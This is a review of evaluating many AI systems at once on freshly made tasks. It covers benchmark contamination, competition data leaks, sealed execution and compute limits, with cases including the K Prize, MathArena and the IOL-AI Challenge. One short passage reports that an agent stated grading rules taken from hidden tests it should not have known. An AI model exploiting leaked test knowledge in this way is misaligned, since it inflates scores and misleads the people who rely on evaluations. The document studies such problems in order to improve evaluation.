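# Testing many AI systems at the same time on the same new tasks

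## What simultaneous evaluation on fresh tasks is, and what is claimed for it

In simultaneous evaluation, many AI systems attempt the same new tasks during one short period, before the tasks or their answers can enter training data. Some mathematics and programming contests for AI systems work this way, and so does a long-running prediction experiment in structural biology. The main alternative is a public test that stays the same for years. The case for simultaneous evaluation starts from a weakness of such tests, which is that their tasks and answers can enter training data.

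Suppose a laboratory scores a language model on a public test, and a year later a rival's newer model scores higher on the same test. The newer model may be better, or the text the rival collected from the web for training may have included the test's questions and answers, since the test was online all that time. Nobody can tell from the two scores alone which explanation is right.

Machine-learning researchers have long guarded against this by fitting a model to one part of their data, the training data, and measuring it on another part, the test data, which they keep out of training. A good score on the test data suggests that the model generalises, meaning that it copes with cases it did not learn from. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when Woody Bledsoe trained a character-recognition program on the handwriting of 40 people and tested it on that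 of ten others. The characters came from a dataset that several laboratories shared. Bledsoe and a co-author had reported 78.4% accuracy for one method, but two researchers at Bell Laboratories got 19.6% when they checked it on the shared dataset, which shows why the field wanted a common test.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. A fixed leaderboard leaves plenty of time for contamination because it keeps the same test set while new systems join the ranking over months or years. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how copies of a new test soon appear on websites, in discussion forums and in derivative datasets. Even a developer who tries to filter out the test may therefore miss some copies.

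*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports how much test material four public base models reproduced. Base models are language models before the further training that turns them into assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the correct answers, though none of that text was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did so for 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case reproduced a typo from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9%.

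The researchers then recomputed each model's average over 20 tests, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. This correction is harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a problem that it can also recite. On HumanEval, it lowers ERNIE's score from 100 to below 4, because ERNIE recited all but a handful of the problems. The other three models have corrected averages between 75 and 79, so ERNIE's real place could be above or below them.

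The same study also compared successive versions of one agent, which is closer still to comparing two scores a year apart. It used Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. By an automatic judge's count, on 9 of 63 tasks the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that appeared in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. The older Kimi K3 did so on one task.

Very little exposure to a test may be enough to inflate a model's score. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained small models on web text mixed with known numbers of copies of a mathematics test. A single copy brought the error below the lowest level they had estimated was possible on clean data with unlimited computing power. Their largest model had only 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not be the same in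 larger models. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) reports from earlier work that overlap between training data and tests does not help every model equally, and that inflated scores need not change the order of a ranking. The ranking would stay the same if contamination raised every system's score by the same amount, but in cases like ERNIE and DeepSeek it plainly does not.

### The argument from AI competitions

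*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim for simultaneous evaluation. It is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. All eleven authors did the work at Kaggle, which hosts AI contests and is owned by Google, itself a developer of language models. They are recommending their employer's product, and they take their examples of well-designed contests from its platform. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the argument step by step, though hardly to dismiss it.

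Sculley and colleagues define an AI competition as a problem that has an objective scoring function and that independent teams attempt in parallel within a limited time. They contrast this with the usual research process, in which one group tests an idea and publishes the result, and another group then tries the next idea. Each pass typically takes several months, so by the time the tenth group runs its test, the questions may have been in circulation for years. In a competition, hundreds or thousands of teams work on the problem at once, and each task is still new to all of them when the organisers score the entries.

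Their other contrast concerns what a test should measure. In classical machine learning, training and test examples are random draws from the same source, so a good test score shows that the model would handle more examples from that source. For a spam filter, this is close to what the user wants. The authors argue that people expect more from generative AI, namely good performance on problems unlike anything in the system's training or development. They picture a small ring around every training example, with no test task allowed inside any ring. They leave open how wide the rings should be, which is a real gap because nobody can say with confidence what the enormous training sets of current models contain.

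Under this stricter standard, the main danger is leakage, which means a system getting information about the answers that it should not have. Contamination is one form of leakage, but others are more unusual. In a Kaggle contest on finding artificial signals in radio-telescope recordings, the organisers processed the files in order of their correct labels and forgot to reset the timestamps, so competitors could predict the labels from the file dates. Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. Under that rule, no public test can last, and later researchers have a much harder time reproducing results.

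The authors propose parallel testing as a solution. Because every team faces the new task at the same time, they write, the format offers "direct apples-to-apples benchmarking and a form of real-time reproduction of results". The first claim is that the scores are comparable, so a higher score means a better system. The second is that many teams working at once take the place of follow-up studies. If 50 of them separately get a method to work, nobody needs to wait for someone to repeat it. The authors support both claims with reasoning and examples of contests, but they don't measure either one.

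For both claims to hold, four premises have to be true.

1. The tasks are new to every entry. An entry is the complete system as tested, including the model, the code around it, the prompts and the settings. If one team's model trained on a near-copy of a task, that team's score is no longer comparable with the rest. Some contests write new problems or collect the test data after the deadline for this reason.

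2. Conditions are equal. Two entries can face identical tasks and still take different tests, if one of them has more computing time, better tools or a person helping. Kaggle can run submitted systems on its own machines without network access, an arrangement known as sealed execution. It keeps the hidden tasks from getting out, and it also gives the organiser some control over what each entry uses.

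3. Score differences are real. On a short test, a lucky guess or two can change the order of the leaders. The more teams enter, the likelier it is that whoever comes first was fortunate as well as good.

4. Entries are independent. A thousand teams that adapt the same open model, and borrow from the same shared code, have run far fewer than a thousand separate trials.

Comparable scores require new tasks, equal conditions and real differences. Reproduction also requires independence, which Kaggle's own observations suggest its contests may lack. Sculley and colleagues praise the open sharing of code and findings in these contests, where the median featured competition drew 1,400 forum messages in a year, but teams that read each other's code are less independent. They also report that combining submissions has brought little or no improvement over the top-ranked ones, and conclude that contests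 extract nearly all the signal in the data. But near-identical entries would produce the same result, because combining systems helps mostly when they make different mistakes.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), written by a group with no stake in Kaggle, takes much the same view of timing. It points out that when a developer's models are tested at different times, questions given to an early model can end up in the training data of a later one. If the test is written after a model has appeared, the test writers can also choose questions that favour or handicap that model. The paper concludes that the fairest score comes from tasks that exist before the model's release, stay secret until all eligible models are tested on them together, and are then retired.

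Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that simultaneous testing has drawbacks. Someone has to keep supplying good tasks, developers have to wait for the next session, and models from different sessions become harder to compare. Although they regard it as the fairest arrangement, in the prototype of PeerBench, their own testing platform, they gave priority instead to scoring each model as soon as it arrives.

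### Open contests and organiser-run panels

"Many systems at once" can refer to two rather different set-ups. One is an open contest, which anyone may enter. Orr and Kang describe a Kaggle contest on distinguishing student essays from machine-written ones, which had 2,516 teams and over 38,900 entries by December 2023. The organiser sets the tasks and rules but has little control over who enters or how much the teams copy from one another.

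In an organiser-run panel, the organisers choose a small number of systems and run them themselves. This makes it much easier to test every model under equal conditions, including in the same harness, the code that prompts a model, gives it tools, and checks or combines its attempts. But a panel has no competing teams, so it falls outside the definition that Sculley and colleagues give, and a handful of systems can provide only a little of the reproduction they describe. The organisers also control the choice of both systems and tasks, so they can bias the comparison without meaning to. Wohnig and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions whose makers kept only items that five chosen models had all failed. That selection puts those five at a disadvantage in any comparison with a new model.

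### Earlier shared-task evaluations

Kaggle inherited most of this from government research programmes. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, dismissed a typical speech-recognition project as "an experience, not an experiment", and most American work in the field stopped or shrank. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman 2010), an obituary of a speech-recognition pioneer, recounts how Charles Wayne started a new programme in 1986 at DARPA, the US defence research agency. All participating groups shared the same training and test material and an automatic metric fixed in advance, which became known as the common task method. The first aim was to reassure sceptics, and researchers grumbled that it was like being back in kindergarten. The method spread to document search in 1992 with the Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC. *Overview of TREC-1* (Harman 1993) describes how 25 systems searched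 about two gigabytes of text and human assessors judged a pool of the top 100 documents from each run. The purpose was to compare a wide range of techniques, and Harman expressly did not want to prove any one system superior. The pool also gave a rough check on whether the systems were independent. With 33 runs it could hold at most 3,300 different documents per topic, and would have held only 100 if all the runs had agreed. In Harman's example it held over a third of the maximum, so the systems were finding different documents.

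Netflix used the format for a public contest in 2006, offering a million dollars for a 10% improvement on its film recommendations. According to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an article in Caltech's magazine, teams could upload predictions for 2.8 million ratings once a day. Netflix had secretly split these ratings into a quiz set, whose scores it published, and a test set, whose scores it kept private and used to decide the prize. Contests still use public and private leaderboards in this way, because a team that tunes its system to the visible score gains nothing on the hidden one. The winners combined 104 algorithms, but Orr and Kang report that Netflix never put the result into service, so even a properly run ranking can reward a system that nobody needs. Each round of the yearly ImageNet contest in image recognition began as much the same kind of simultaneous evaluation,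 with new images and a deadline. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the organisers kept nearly all the test answers hidden. After each contest they opened a server where researchers could continue to score new systems, which turned that round into a fixed leaderboard.

The closest match to the modern proposal is CASP, an experiment in predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules, which has run every two years since 1994 (*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*). Laboratories that are about to determine a structure send the molecule's sequence to the organisers, teams submit predictions, and assessors later compare these with the experimental result. Since the answers are not yet public when the teams make their predictions, no training set can have collected them from the web. CASP (2026) bars assessors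 from competing in the part of the experiment that they judge, and closed its latest prediction season on 11 September 2026. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 research groups applied 200 methods to 101 targets in the 2024 round. The targets were about as fresh as they could be, but the methods were less independent. The large majority incorporated some version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction system, and in most categories the best group did only slightly better than AlphaFold alone.

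## Finding tasks that no entrant has seen

Scores from a round are comparable only if the tasks are new to every entry. Organisers try to guarantee this by controlling the order in which the task is created, its answer is found, and developers stop changing their systems. If developers stop before anyone has found the answer, no system can have trained on it. Few subjects allow this order, so organisers also use weaker arrangements that are quicker or cheaper.

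### Writing new problems

An organiser can commission new problems and keep them secret. Sculley and colleagues give the example of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of Kaggle contests. An international team of mathematicians wrote new problems for it at the level of national olympiads, along with solutions. Teams submit their systems, and Kaggle runs them on the hidden problems. First Proof, a set of tests in research mathematics, uses questions that mathematicians have answered in their own work but not yet published.

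This rules out word-for-word copies in the training data, as long as the problems stay secret. But the answers exist before the contest, so a single careless email can spoil the test. Sealed execution protects the problems while the systems run, but the strongest commercial models run only on their developers' servers, so the problems must be sent there. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest built on visual puzzles, accept this for the 120 puzzles behind their interim leaderboard. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), these puzzles are unpublished but have been given to commercial models, which leaves some risk of leakage. Many providers let customers turn off prompt logging, but Sculley and colleagues point out that the organiser must then trust the provider to keep that policy and every researcher who handles the test to follow it without error.

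Problems can also leak before the contest starts, when their authors try drafts on a few commercial models to see whether they are hard enough. Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of test to select its questions.

The main expense is expert time. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, note that Humanity's Last Exam needed a prize pool of $500,000 to attract contributions. A contest organiser has this expense in every round, because a problem is no longer fresh once someone has published it or sent it to an outside server.

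### Predicting answers that nobody knows yet

Secrecy matters much less if a task's answer does not exist yet. The CASP experiment uses such tasks to test predictions of protein structure, and the Critical Assessment of Function Annotation (CAFA) uses them to test predictions of what proteins do in the cell. CAFA 5, the fifth round, ran on Kaggle in 2023 and drew 1,625 teams.

CAFA scheduled the release of its target proteins for 17 April 2023 and set a prediction deadline of 21 August. Everyone could see the proteins' sequences, but the databases did not yet contain the experimental results that would establish the functions in question. After the deadline, the organisers waited for new laboratory findings to accumulate and expected to produce the final scores around January 2024. Entrants could study the targets for as long as they liked during the contest, because there was no answer key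 to find or steal. Forecasting tournaments for AI systems, like the one in Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, also collect predictions before the answers are known, using questions about future events.

*LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring method in which a system submits pairs of a protein and a function, each with a confidence score. The functions come from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary. Precision is the share of the system's predictions that experiments confirmed, and recall is the share of confirmed functions that it predicted. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Assessors calculate F1 at many confidence thresholds and report each system's best value.

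Unlike a test with a finished answer key, this method penalizes correct predictions that experiments have not yet confirmed as if they were wrong. The waiting period is typically four to six months, and laboratories confirm only some functions in that time. Suppose a system predicts four functions for a protein and three are correct. If experiments have confirmed only one by the time of scoring, its precision on that protein is 25% instead of 75%.

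This changes the ranking only if it hurts some systems more than others. The previous round offers some evidence, because its organisers let answers accumulate for five years. *On the state of protein function prediction* covers 148 methods from 70 research groups and finds that rankings stayed stable over those years in the traditional settings. They were less stable for proteins that already had some experimentally confirmed functions and then gained more of the same broad type. In the traditional settings, a short wait therefore seems enough to rank the methods, even if their absolute scores are too low.

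Some answers may also have been published before the deadline. Database curators take many entries from published papers, so a function can appear in print before the deadline and reach the database after it. *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* (De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues, 2026) describes how the CAFA 5 organisers checked for this kind of problem by scoring the entries separately on a strict set of unpublished annotations, as well as on successive releases of the database. The paper also reports that the entries improved on all methods from the earlier rounds.

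Phan and colleagues have built a server, LAFA, to shorten the wait. It stores each method as a package that runs without a network connection, and rescores its predictions whenever the database publishes new annotations, about every eight weeks. Developers no longer have to wait up to three years for the next CAFA round, and a correct prediction that laboratories confirm late can still earn credit. In a small first trial, the researchers tested three submitted methods and four simple baselines on 7,401 proteins, using predictions they generated retrospectively.

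This design suits few subjects because it needs a steady supply of questions that people will answer for reasons unrelated to the contest. Biology laboratories provide that supply for CAFA at no charge, but mathematics has no equivalent, since nobody can predict which open problems mathematicians will solve by a given date.

### Collecting the tasks after the deadline

A third arrangement uses tasks and answers that come into existence only after the teams hand in their systems. The WSDM Cup, another Kaggle contest that Sculley and colleagues describe, asked teams to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. After the deadline, the organisers collected new conversations and ratings and scored the systems on them.

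The best-known contest of this type, the Konwinski Prize or K Prize, is about programming. It is based on SWE-bench, a test that gives a system a real issue, such as a bug report, from a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The system has to change the code so that a set of automatic tests passes. Both the issues and their solutions are public. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, wrote in *Konwinski Prize* (2024) that he had always wondered how the leaderboard would change if they weren't. He offered a million dollars to the first open-source system to solve 90% of a contamination-free version.

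Teams could use only open-source code and models with published weights. Entries closed in March 2025 with 616 teams, as Konwinski reported in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*. The systems stayed frozen for three months while the organisers gathered new GitHub issues. Kaggle then ran the systems on those issues on its own infrastructure, without network access. Cutting off the network was essential because people fix GitHub issues in public, so a system with web access could have looked up many of the solutions by the time of the test.

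The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. Konwinski had announced that work on a next phase was under way, but no results from a second round appear to have been published. The 7.5% therefore comes from only one batch of issues, attempted with the open models of early 2025.

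Freezing the systems rules out contamination almost completely. But it also means the results are out of date by the time they come out, because open models improved during the three-month wait and no team could switch to a better one. The organisers also cannot know in advance how many suitable issues there will be or how hard they will be.

### Why 7.5% is not a corrected SWE-bench score

When Konwinski launched the K Prize, the best system on the SWE-bench website scored 55%, according to Semafor's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*. The difference between 55% and 7.5% does not necessarily show how much contamination had inflated the public scores, although the Digital Watch article suggests that it does by contrasting the K Prize with a test whose material models may have trained on.

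But the contest changed more than the date of the issues. On the public leaderboard, developers could use the strongest commercial models over the internet and pay for as much computing as they wanted. K Prize teams had to fit an open model and all its attempts into the hardware and time that Kaggle allowed, and the contest was aimed at smaller models. These limits would probably have lowered scores even on the old SWE-bench issues.

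The issues were different as well. The 55% very probably refers to SWE-bench Verified, a selection from which human annotators had removed unclear issues and tests that rejected valid solutions. Its problems come from 12 Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, which announced that the company would stop reporting scores on this increasingly contaminated test. New issues from other projects could easily be harder or less clear about what the system should do.

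A later analysis gives a rough idea of how much of the gap contamination could explain. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the cases it identified as contaminated from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated the scores of the ten best submissions. The largest drop was 11.8% of the original score, which would take 55% down to about 49%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related test, the largest drop was 55.9%, which would take 55% down to about 24%, still three times the winning K Prize score.

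This calculation is limited because the submissions that *BenchChecker* analysed came from a later period than the 55% system, and because the method can remove only the contamination it detects. It still makes contamination unlikely to be the only cause. Isolating the effect of contamination would require running the same system on the old and new issues under the same computing limits. The K Prize ranked 616 teams on issues that none of them could have seen, and that ranking does not depend on the comparison with SWE-bench. Konwinski's question about what would happen to the public leaderboard is still open, because the systems on it did not take part.

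### Olympiads and newly published text

An organiser with less money can use tasks that other people produce on a schedule. Mathematics olympiads and university contests publish new problems every year, and their setters have already checked them for originality. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, is an organiser-run panel that uses problems from such contests. By the time of their 2025 paper, Balunovic and colleagues had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

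When a contest takes place, the researchers extract the problems, check them for typing errors and run the selected models within hours or a few days at most. In the answer-based contests, each model attempts every problem four times and its score is the average. A program checks numerical answers, and two human judges grade each written proof. All the experiments in the paper cost about $2,000 in fees to model providers, which is very little compared with the prize money for Humanity's Last Exam.

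The leaderboard marks every model released after the contest date. The release date is a proxy for when the developer collected the training data, which outsiders usually cannot check. A model released before the contest cannot have trained on its problems unless the developer quietly updated it in the few days between the contest and MathArena's test. Balunovic and colleagues consider this unlikely because training takes much longer. A model released afterwards may have seen the problems, so the mark is a warning rather than proof of contamination.

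To see how much such exposure could matter, the researchers compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American qualifying contest. One edition may be easier, so they used human results to adjust for difficulty. If the top 10% of students score higher in one year, models should too. Many models beat this expectation on the 2024 problems, often by 10% to 20%, and one model, QwQ-Preview-32B, beat it by about 40%. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent university contest. The 2024 problems had been online for about a year, and the pattern is what one would expect if many developers had trained on the more famous contest.

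However, the date rule does not keep later models out of the table. In the paper's main ranking, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 lead with averages of 91.3%, 90.6% and 90.4% on four contests held from February to May 2025. Their developers released all three between July and September 2025, so their scores carry the warning. The paper's statement that testing on new contests eliminates contamination holds only for models that existed when the contests were held, which excludes these three. As newer models are added, each contest gradually becomes a fixed leaderboard.

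Testers who reuse other people's contests also can't choose the number of problems or their difficulty. An olympiad can have as few as six problems. The researchers expected the best models to solve nearly everything in the answer-based contests, possibly as early as 2026, and a limited number of harder contests take place each year.

Newly published text is far more plentiful. *Uncheatable Eval* collects recent news, fiction, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and computer code, and measures how well base models predict it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Nobody has to write questions or grade answers, because the text already contains the correct next token.

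The measure comes from data compression. If a model gives the token that actually follows a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store it, which is one bit for a probability of one half and ten bits for about one in a thousand. Adding these up over a document gives its ideal code length B. The researchers divide B by the size of the original text, where n is its length in bytes of eight bits each:

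compression rate = 100 × B / (8 × n)

A lower rate means better prediction. The July 2026 edition tested 80 models on 7,000 texts, 500 in each of 14 categories. Gemma-4-31B averaged 6.00%, so a text of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, would shrink to about 480 bits. The much smaller Falcon-H1-0.5B averaged 9.88%.

For base models this solves the supply problem, and the researchers found that models with better compression also tended to score higher on MMLU, a common multiple-choice test. But the method works only with models that reveal the probability of each token, and predicting an article is a different skill from solving a problem. Recent text is also not always new. A news report can repeat sentences from last year's coverage, and a program may contain code that its author copied from an older project. The researchers say that a recent publication date does not prove that a test is clean.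 In 2026, language models also write a good deal of what appears online, and a model might more easily predict text that it or a closely related model had produced.

### Leaks inside the contest data

Even data that nobody has seen can reveal the answers. Sculley and colleagues collected examples of this from more than a decade of Kaggle contests, whose organisers they describe as competent and careful.

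The contest on finding artificial signals in radio-telescope recordings, run with the SETI project Breakthrough Listen, had a second leak besides the file timestamps. The organisers had adjusted the artificial signals so that their average and spread matched the real background noise. But the program that made the signals stored 16-bit numbers, while the background recordings used 32-bit numbers. The rounding left tiny differences in average and spread, so a system could tell the two kinds of file apart and score well without learning what a signal looks like.

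In the TalkingData contest on detecting fraud in mobile advertising, the order of the rows revealed information about the answers, because positive cases always came after negative ones with the same timestamp. Shuffling the data is the usual remedy, but in a contest on predicting how fast AI programs would run, the organisers shuffled two parts of the data with the same random seed. This put both parts in the same hidden order, and teams improved their scores by applying the order of one part to the other.

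The leak in the LANL Earthquake Prediction contest came from a research paper that described the test data with summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found the paper and used it.

Collecting the data after the deadline would have prevented the LANL leak, because nobody could have published a description of data that did not yet exist. It would not have prevented the other leaks, which arose when the organisers prepared the files. Nor does it help with tasks that contain their own solutions, since a new task can do so as easily as an old one. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined the issues that one agent based on GPT-4 had apparently fixed in SWE-bench Verified. In 37 cases, the description or discussion on GitHub already stated the solution. Removing these cases, along with fixes that passed the tests but were wrong or incomplete, lowered the agent's score from 22.4% to 10.0%.

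### Do thousands of teams expose leaks quickly?

Sculley and colleagues regard the crowd as a safeguard because, with many thousands of teams at work, they write, leaks are "rapidly discovered, shared, and addressed" for everyone at the same time. This is plausible, since a large crowd is more likely than a small group of organisers to include someone who looks at file dates or compares the rounding of numbers, and that person can easily tell the others on Kaggle's forums.

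The paper gives no figures to support this, such as how many leaks Kaggle has recorded, how long each one lasted before anybody reported it, or how many came to light only after the deadline. Its account of the LANL contest suggests the opposite, since only a few teams found the description of the test data and they used it to their own advantage. When prize money is at stake, a team has a reason to keep a leak secret, because it can use the leak to move up the ranking and would lose its lead by posting the discovery on the forum.

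The examples are also a biased sample, because they leave out leaks that no team noticed or that a winning team never mentioned. A system may exploit a leak without its developers knowing. For example, a model that learns from row order gets a better score, which the team may attribute to the model's design.

Organisers of large contests can still make basic mistakes. EEG2025, a recent competition on interpreting recordings of brain activity, attracted 1,183 teams and more than 8,000 submissions. In their closing statement, the organisers admitted that they had failed to randomise samples, an error similar to the one at TalkingData. A jury reviewed the top entries and left the order of the leading teams unchanged.

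When a contest hides its test data, teams can inspect the training files but not the test files, so they can find only leaks that show up in both. If the organisers collect the test data after the deadline, nobody outside can check it until the scoring is over. Hiding the test files also stops teams from deliberately exploiting flaws in them. Kaggle could use its own records to test whether crowds find leaks quickly and share them, by comparing the date a submission first used each known leak with the date someone first reported it. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that large contests find more leaks than small ones, but there is little basis for believing that they find them quickly or share them with everyone.

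### Unpublished tasks and unfamiliar tasks

All these methods establish that a task was unpublished when the developers finished their systems. Sculley and colleagues also require a test task to be unlike anything the system has met before. They picture rings around the training examples, and a new task can easily be similar enough to an example to fall inside its ring.

Balunovic and colleagues looked for such cases with an AI research tool that searches the web. They found that 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and one of the 30 in HMMT 2025 were already online in a similar form, even though experienced organisers had vetted the problems for originality. Most were among the easier problems, and the researchers concluded that they had not affected the overall results. The search may have missed some, since two problems can share the same key idea but have no wording in common. The web today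 is also only a rough guide to what a developer collected for training.

In CAFA, predicting a protein's function from its resemblance to known proteins is part of the task. One standard baseline finds known proteins with a similar sequence and copies their functions to the target. This works because related proteins often have related functions, even though no laboratory has examined the target itself. A biologist with an unstudied protein would welcome such a prediction, so there is no reason to exclude these targets. Likewise, a programmer will be happy if a system can fix a new bug because the bug resembles many old ones.

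Sculley and colleagues place the AI Mathematical Olympiad among contests whose test data does not resemble the training data. Their evidence is that mathematicians wrote the problems specially for it, but this supports only the claim that the problems were unpublished. National olympiad problems tend to draw on a familiar set of techniques, and training on thousands of older problems covers most of them. Organisers can seldom check whether new problems resemble a system's training data, because they do not have that data.

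High scores on unseen data can also depend on quirks of one dataset. After one track of a diagnosis contest on the platform Zindi had an unexpected winner, an organiser explained to participants that the track's other submissions had either produced high scores that the organisers could not reproduce or failed to generalise to other test sets.

A new task's resemblance to older ones makes a ranking unfair only if it favours some entries over others. If every model has been trained on the same old olympiad problems, a new problem that resembles them is fair to all, though it reveals little about how the models would perform on an unfamiliar one. But if one developer collected the forum thread that discusses a near-copy of an AIME 2025 problem and another missed it, the first developer's model has an advantage, even though neither model had seen the problem itself before the contest.

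## Giving every entry the same hardware, time and tools

Even on new tasks, scores are comparable only if the entries work under the same conditions. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students get two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems, three in each session. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal, but it took two to three days of computation, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. The extra time made the test much easier for the system than for the students. The next year, Google's system solved five problems within the time limit.

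A time limit does little to make a contest fair if teams can use any hardware they like. A system running on a thousand processors can try a thousand solutions while a system on one processor tries one. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* describes how AI systems often generate several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, and compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best paper. A contest can allow this and still be fair if it limits the total computing each team can use. Each team then has to choose between more attempts and a larger model.

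Tools and network access matter too. A model that can run code may test thousands of cases by brute force, and a model with web access could pass the problem to a stronger one. The organiser also has to limit the number of submissions, because every score on a public leaderboard gives a team some information about the hidden tasks. Human help is harder to control, and the First Proof tests had to deal with it.

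### How sealed execution works

Sealed execution fixes most of these conditions at once, because every entry runs on the organiser's machine. A good example is the 2026 IOL-AI Challenge, an open contest described in *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026). It used that year's problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), an annual competition for secondary school students. A typical problem gives words or sentences in a language the student has almost certainly never met, along with translations. The student works out the rules and uses them to translate new examples. The five problems covered languages such as Komnzo and Central Alaskan Yup'ik, and the organisers divided them into 14 tasks.

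Over one month, 46 teams made 731 submissions. Each submission went through the same steps:

1. Members of the olympiad's jury and problem committee uploaded the problems to a private dataset. Neither the teams nor the other organisers saw them.
2. The team put its model and a script for running it in a public repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The package had to be complete, since the script could not download anything during the test.
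3. The organisers' system ran the script on a single Nvidia T4, a small graphics processor (GPU) with 16 gigabytes of memory. It had no network access, and the system stopped it after 30 minutes.
4. The script wrote its answers to a file, which the organisers' server compared with the official solutions. The team saw its score on eight of the tasks or, if the run had failed, part of the error log.
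5. A team could submit up to ten times a day, and it chose two submissions for the private leaderboard.

The lack of a network connection protected the problems and also stopped scripts from calling a commercial model. Submissions closed on 26 July, the day the olympiad began, so nobody could adapt a system to the published problems. One weakness was that the private leaderboard covered all the tasks, including the eight that teams had been tuning their systems on for a month.

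This arrangement makes the teams do a lot of packaging work. Of the 731 submissions, 141 failed. The most common cause, in 54 cases, was software libraries that did not match the organisers' machine. Another 27 submissions exceeded the time or memory limit. In 19 cases the team had packaged its files wrongly for offline use, for example by leaving in code that tried to connect to Hugging Face. Teams could correct such errors and try again, and 42 of the 46 teams had a scored final submission.

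Sealed execution also leaves one large inequality in place, because a team can spend as much as it likes on training before the test. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a contest planned around systems from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), tries to reduce this advantage by supplying computing time. Teams can apply for up to 10,000 hours on an Nvidia H200, a powerful data-centre GPU, which is more than a year of continuous use of one chip (*AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, 2026). Good open models may also narrow the gap. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that an open model with no further training scored 42 out of 50 in AIMO's third contest, against a top leaderboard score of 46.

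### What a tight limit rewards

AIMO's second contest, Progress Prize 2, shows how much the limits can shape an entry. Each submission had five hours on four L4 GPUs, without internet access, to solve 50 unpublished problems, an average of six minutes per problem. The problems arrived one at a time, so a system could not look through the whole set before deciding how to divide its time.

A team from the chipmaker Nvidia won with 34 correct answers. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) explain in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* that much of their work went into speed. The system allowed 350 seconds for each problem and could spend up to 210 more on a hard one, using time saved on easier ones. It worked on several solutions at once and could stop early when the first few to finish agreed, for example four or five out of 16.

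The team also stored the model's weights with fewer bits and added a small second network that predicted the next few tokens for the main model to check. Together these changes raised the speed from 210 to 554 tokens per second, with little effect on accuracy in the team's own tests. Storing the weights with only four bits per number reduced accuracy too much, from 82.7% to 72.7% on the 2024 edition of AIME, the American qualifying contest.

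The researchers left out one of their best ideas, having the model compare its candidate solutions and pick the most promising, because there was no time to run it. Late in the contest they also had a model that did much better in their own tests but never got a high contest score. One possible reason is that its solutions were about 10% longer. The extra length did no harm in their tests, which gave each solution a fixed allowance of tokens, but in the contest it used up time needed for harder problems. The team also suspected chance, since scores on a leaderboard of 50 problems are rather erratic. If length was the reason, the time limit reversed the order of two of the team's models.

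The limits in the IOL-AI Challenge were tighter still. Nine of the top ten entries used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the largest that would fit on the T4 and finish in time. The organisers had also presented this model in their tutorial, and 29 of the 42 final submissions used the same version of it, so the entries may not count as fully independent. Sánchez and colleagues found that the winner scored 19.8 out of 100, while the organisers' baseline with that model scored 9.4. The difference came from how the teams ran the model and processed its answers. For example, the leading entries switched off a setting that discourages repetition, because words in these languages often repeat the same characters.

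Asking a model to reason step by step often helps with puzzles, and 33 teams tried it. The 25 teams that submitted versions both with and without it scored 1.55 points lower on average with it. None of the top ten used it. The reasoning took up time and made the final answers harder to extract, and several leading entries could use only 192 to 900 tokens per problem. It might well have helped if each run had been allowed several hours.

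These results are useful to someone who has to run a small model on cheap hardware, but they are a poor guide to which method would win with more computing. Sculley and colleagues claim that contests extract nearly all the signal in the data, but only "within the competition's constraints". A team can come close to the best result possible with one T4 in half an hour and still be very far from what is possible without those limits.

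Identical conditions do not guarantee identical scores either. The entries in first and fifth place at the IOL-AI Challenge ran the same script, apart from differences in spacing, because one team could copy another's public repository. They scored 19.8 and 16.7, a difference the organisers attributed to variation between runs.

### The same problems without the limits

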